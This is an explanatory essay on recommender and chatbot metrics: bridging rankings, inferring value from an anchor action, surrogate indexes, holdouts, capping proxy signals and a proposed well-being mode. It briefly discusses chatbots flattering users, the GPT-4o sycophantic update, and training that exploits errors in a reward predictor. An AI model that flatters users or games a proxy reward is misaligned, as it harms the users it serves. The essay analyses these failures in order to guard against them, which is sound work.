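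Across the five rankings, hostility between political sides fell by 0.027 standard deviations. As part of this, the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties narrowed by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-point scale. Active use fell by about 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, and rose by 19 on X, so a platform could make such a change without losing much engagement.

But participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, and their well-being did not measurably change. Less hostility may still be good for a country, so the result supports these rankings more as a public benefit than as a way to raise user value.

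The extension worked only on desktop computers, and creators had no reason to respond to a feed that so few people saw. Stray and colleagues expect larger benefits if a platform adopted such a ranking, partly because creators would adapt to it. Some creators might write more thoughtful posts, but others would learn which phrases the software wrongly scores as thoughtful.

### Anchoring value to one action

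Instead of asking users whether they valued an item, a platform can try to infer it from several of their actions together. This is difficult because the logs don't show what users valued, so engineers have no correct answers to train a model on. Milli and colleagues treated value as a hidden yes-or-no variable and fixed its relation to one strongly informative action, the *anchor*. In their study of Twitter notifications, the anchor was the "See less often" button, which they assumed nobody presses on a notification they value.

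Presses of one button can be used to estimate how often other actions indicate value. In an invented example, suppose users press the button on 4% of the notifications that they click but do not value. When they click and then watch a video, they press it only 1.2% of the time. Every press marks an unvalued notification, so about 1.2/4, or 30%, of the notifications with a watched video were unvalued. Watching the video therefore implies a 70% chance that the user valued the notification. Engineers can repeat the calculation for replies, retweets or combinations of actions.

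This works only if, when users click a notification they do not value, those who watch the video are as likely to press the button as those who do not watch it. A press must also mean the same thing whether or not the user clicked first.

Clicking affects how often people press the button to see fewer notifications like the one they received, because they often open a notification before deciding they want fewer like it. Milli and colleagues assumed a 50% chance that a user valued a notification before the user took any action. When their model left out the effect of clicks on button presses, most actions lowered that chance, and a click lowered it to 32%. With the effect included, the chance rose to 65% after a click, 77% after watching a video and 93% after a reply.

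The 4% in the example is not in the logs either, since nobody knows which clicked notifications users valued. To estimate such figures, Milli and colleagues compared notifications Twitter sent at random with those its algorithm chose. They assumed that users valued none of the random notifications and half of the algorithm's choices. They describe this as a rough method that needs care.

The result also inherits every weakness of the anchor. A "favorite" would be a poor anchor because people use it to bookmark a tweet or to end a conversation. "See less often" is better, but someone who believes a false video has no reason to press it, so the model may count that video as valued. Some people also use such buttons to make other people's posts less visible.

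The published test mainly checked whether the inferred values put the actions in a sensible order. Milli and colleagues recommend comparing those values with survey answers, and watching for complaints and users leaving once a platform optimises for the values, but they had not yet done either.

### Helping users without measuring value

In *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024) argue that a platform can greatly increase user value without measuring it. In their model, the platform shows two items at each visit, and the user picks one or neither. Engagement is how often the user picks an item. Popular items are worth 1 to everyone on average, while niche items are worth −1 to most people and a great deal to a few.

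If users who would love the niche items are rare enough, the platform maximises engagement by always showing two popular items, so it never finds out who those users are. The alternative policy starts by showing one item of each kind. It keeps offering both to users who pick the niche item and soon switches to only popular items for everyone else. If the platform gives each future visit 99% of the weight of the one before, this policy lowers engagement by 0.12% and raises users' total benefit by 53.4%.

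Such a lopsided trade is possible because engagement is capped but benefit is not. Suppose one user in 1,000 loves niche items. The model then sets their value to that user at 999. Finding this person raises the average benefit per visit by about 1 (999/1,000), from about 1.86 with popular items alone. But this user would have picked something on 84% of visits anyway, so engagement can rise by at most 16 percentage points for one person in 1,000. The other 999 usually see the unwanted niche item once and lose a little.

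Nearly all of the 53% therefore goes to one person in 1,000. The figure is so large because the model makes niche items more valuable to their fans as those fans become rarer. The general pattern is more robust than the exact figure. In simulations with other distributions of taste, none of which the platform knew in advance, a similar policy again gave users much more benefit while giving up very little engagement when strong niche tastes were uncommon.

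People in this model also always choose what is best for them. The policy helps a platform discover good items it would otherwise miss, but it does nothing about videos that are hard to stop watching or that contain false claims. Besbes and colleagues leave inconsistent preferences to later work.

### Waiting for later outcomes

Launch tests usually last a week or two, but some effects take much longer to appear. To detect these, a company can keep a *holdout group*, a random set of users who don't receive a change for months or years.

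Cunningham and colleagues describe two cases in which the early result was misleading. Facebook switched off some of its quality rules for a random group of users, which mostly let in more clickbait and pages built to show ads. After a month, these users were seeing about 0.4% more posts than others, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, the change had lowered watch time by 0.5% after three weeks but eventually raised it.

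Holdouts are slow, and the company has to maintain an old version and give some people what it believes is a worse service. It also learns little about creators from them, because creators respond to what most users see.

The economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang proposed a faster method called the *surrogate index*:

1. Use past data to build a model that predicts a late outcome from several early ones.
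2. Run a short experiment and record the early outcomes in both groups.
3. Predict the late outcome for each person in the experiment. The difference between the two groups' averages is the estimated long-term effect.

Suppose that 60% of users who save something in their first week are still active after six months, compared with 40% of those who save nothing. If a new version raises the share who save from 20% to 25%, the index predicts that six-month retention will rise from 44% to 45%.

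The prediction is right only if the new version affects retention entirely through the early outcomes in the model and those outcomes still predict retention as they did before. A pop-up that keeps prompting people to save things would break the first condition, and the surrogate paradox is an extreme case of this. Using several early outcomes captures more of the ways the new version can affect retention. In data from a Californian job-training programme, Athey and her co-authors found that the first year and a half of employment records were enough to estimate the programme's effect on employment over nine years.

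Employment was an outcome the trainees wanted, but technology companies more often choose retention as the late outcome. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) looked for behaviour that predicts when an occasional user of Pinterest, where people collect images, will become a regular one. They studied people who had been active on at most one day in each of two weeks. About 4% of them then became active on at least three days in each of two weeks.

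Saving images and exploring related ones predicted this change. Light browsing across many topics seemed to predict it too, but the relationship reversed once the researchers accounted for how many images a person had seen. People also came back sooner after longer sessions. These findings are observational, and someone planning a wedding will save more images and return sooner whatever Pinterest recommends.

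The researchers then used some of these actions as *downstream rewards*, which credit a recommendation for what the user does later in the session. A/B tests of these rewards give better evidence about causes. When Pinterest rewarded recommendations that led to downloads and screenshots, sessions with at least one meaningful action rose by 0.36% and weekly active users by about 0.1%. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports a similar gain of 0.1% in active users from a model of when Pinterest users return to images they saved. Nearly all of these outcomes measure how much people use the site, so they don't show whether users benefited.

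Habit can raise all of these measures without benefiting the user. Suppose an evening on an app is worth 3 to someone whose alternative is worth 4, so she stays away. The company then adds daily reminders and rewards for unbroken streaks. The resulting habit adds 2 to the app's pull when she decides what to do, but adds nothing to the value of the evening. The app's pull is now 5 against the alternative's 4, so she opens it every night and is worse off by 1 each time.

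A surrogate index could perfectly predict whether a user will return, and a year-long holdout would confirm the prediction, even if she returns out of habit and gets no benefit. To separate habit from benefit, a company could turn off reminders for a random group of users and ask them a month later whether they want the reminders back.

### Optimising less hard

A company can also keep an imperfect signal and limit how much depends on it. In the example of the 100 videos, suppose the platform ignores differences in click rate above 8% and chooses at random among the 26 videos that reach that level. Five videos chosen this way have an average value of about 6.3, compared with −5 for the five most clicked.

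The cap leads to worse choices when clicks are a reliable signal of value. Without the misleading videos, the five most clicked would have an average value of 9.8, but five chosen under the cap would average only 9.0. The cap also fails if it is too high. A cap of 11% would leave the misleading videos on top.

Meta applies a similar limit to its question about returning for more. It promotes a video only if the predicted chance of a favourable answer is above 76%, and demotes it only if the chance is below 38%. Every promoted video gets the same bonus, so raising a prediction from 80% to 99% doesn't increase it. In the 14-day test, sessions per user rose by only 0.03%, while viewers reported less content and pressed "not interested" less often. Some platforms also cap the influence of reports and blocks, because organised groups use them to attack other people's posts.

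Giving a doubtful signal a small weight is simpler, but it may only slow the damage, as the farewells in Meta's experiment with hearts showed. Engineers can also choose weights that protect the wrong thing. Pinterest's engineers set the weights on their longer-term signals so that immediate engagement stays level, which rules out changes that would help users but reduce engagement.

Deciding when to stop training early requires a separate measure. A chatbot developer might have people judge 500 answers after every 100 training steps and stop when the ratings no longer rise. If the developer saves 50 versions and picks the one with the best ratings, part of its lead will be due to luck, so the developer should check the choice against a fresh set of judgements.

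Some failures don't show up in any metric, which is the best reason to let people block a launch, as OpenAI promised to do after the GPT-4o update. Meta's limit on win rates gives staff another reason to hesitate, because under it an unusually high score counts as a warning.

A veto takes time. It will sometimes stop a good change because reviewers' tastes differ from users', and it can fail to stop a bad one if reviewers read too few conversations to find a rare harm or managers overrule them to meet a growth target. Agreeing before the test on what evidence would lift a block makes it harder for managers to explain away a warning afterwards.

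### Training for well-being

*Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) proposes that chatbot companies offer at least one mode optimised for users' long-term well-being instead of their approval of the next reply. Users would opt in and pick a role for the chatbot. A concierge would carry out requests, a collaborator would work through problems with them, and a coach would challenge them. The chatbot would briefly explain any disagreement, and users could overrule it.

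One example is a user who keeps asking for reassurance about a romantic interest's ambiguous signals. Answering once that the other person is probably busy may be reasonable. But weeks of such answers can delay an honest look at the situation, and no rating of a single reply would reveal the problem.

Anderson and colleagues suggest three kinds of training signal, listed here from cheapest to most expensive, each with a likely weakness.

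| Training signal | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Score each reply for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as keeping sympathy separate from agreement | The chatbot may learn to display the features without helping anyone |
| Predict from part of a conversation how things will turn out | Training may exploit errors in the prediction |
| Compare whole conversations by how much users later regret them or how clearly they see their situation | Few people may answer, and people whom the chatbot misled may have no regrets |

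Predicting a conversation's outcome raises the same problem as the surrogate index, because advice can change people's lives in ways the conversation does not show.

Critics could object that asking people about their relationships weeks later would give companies even more intimate data. Anderson and colleagues answer that follow-ups should be voluntary and minimal, and that companies already optimise measures such as retention, which can affect people's lives without anyone auditing the results. Letting users choose the mode answers much of the charge of paternalism, but Anderson and colleagues concede that defaults and labels still steer people.

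Defaults could also affect how many people such a mode reaches. According to a 2021 internal Meta document cited by Cunningham and colleagues, only 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to turn the setting on, while 35% left them hidden when that was the default. A well-being mode that users have to find and switch on might therefore reach very few people, and those who enjoy flattery have little reason to look for it.

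Anderson and colleagues have not built or tested such a mode. Developers' stated aims are mixed. OpenAI said it put users' goals ahead of time spent, but it also set staff a target for daily users. Meta openly made engagement the goal for its AI characters.

Cancelling a popular version because it was bad for people would be better evidence of a company's priorities. OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o is the closest example so far, though few people still used the model by then.

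### Checking a candidate signal

Suppose a company is thinking of training its home-repair chatbot on how often users save an answer. In past data, the repair worked for 72% of users who saved the answer and 57% of those who did not. The correlation is promising, but it comes from a time when nobody was trying to increase saving.

The company needs a measure of value that does not depend on how users felt about the answer. A week after each conversation, it pays users to send a photograph that shows whether the repair worked. It randomly assigns users to the current chatbot or one of three new versions and collects 40,000 reports for each, enough to detect a difference of about one percentage point. These are the invented results:

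| Version | Users who save the answer | Repairs that work |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 20% | 60% |
| Clearer steps | 24% | 66% |
| Warmer tone | 25% | 59% |
| Asks for the appliance's model number first | 18% | 67% |

Users save answers most often from the version with the warmer tone, which has the lowest rate of successful repairs, and least often from the version that asks for the model number, which has the highest. Users evidently save answers for their tone as well as their quality, so the company should not choose between versions by saves alone.

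The averages do not show what happens at the extremes. The company can have electricians and plumbers check the 1% of answers for which its reward model predicts the highest save rates. If these are worse than the rest of the top tenth, training for ever higher scores will probably do harm, and the company has an idea of where to cap them.

It should also look at subgroups. If beginners are a quarter of users, the one-point fall in successful repairs with the warmer tone could combine a seven-point fall among beginners with a one-point rise among everyone else. Pinterest had this kind of problem when it began to penalise images that people opened and closed within a second. Overall results on its home feed improved, but less active users became less likely to return. Pinterest fixed this by lowering the limit to half a second for those users.

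If the company still wants to train on saves, it can train a version that gives them a small weight and collect repair reports again. It should keep that weight if, for example, saves rise to 26% and successful repairs to 63%, but doubling the weight raises saves to 31% and lowers successful repairs to 58%. It will need new reports after each retraining, because the old ones describe answers that the chatbot no longer writes.
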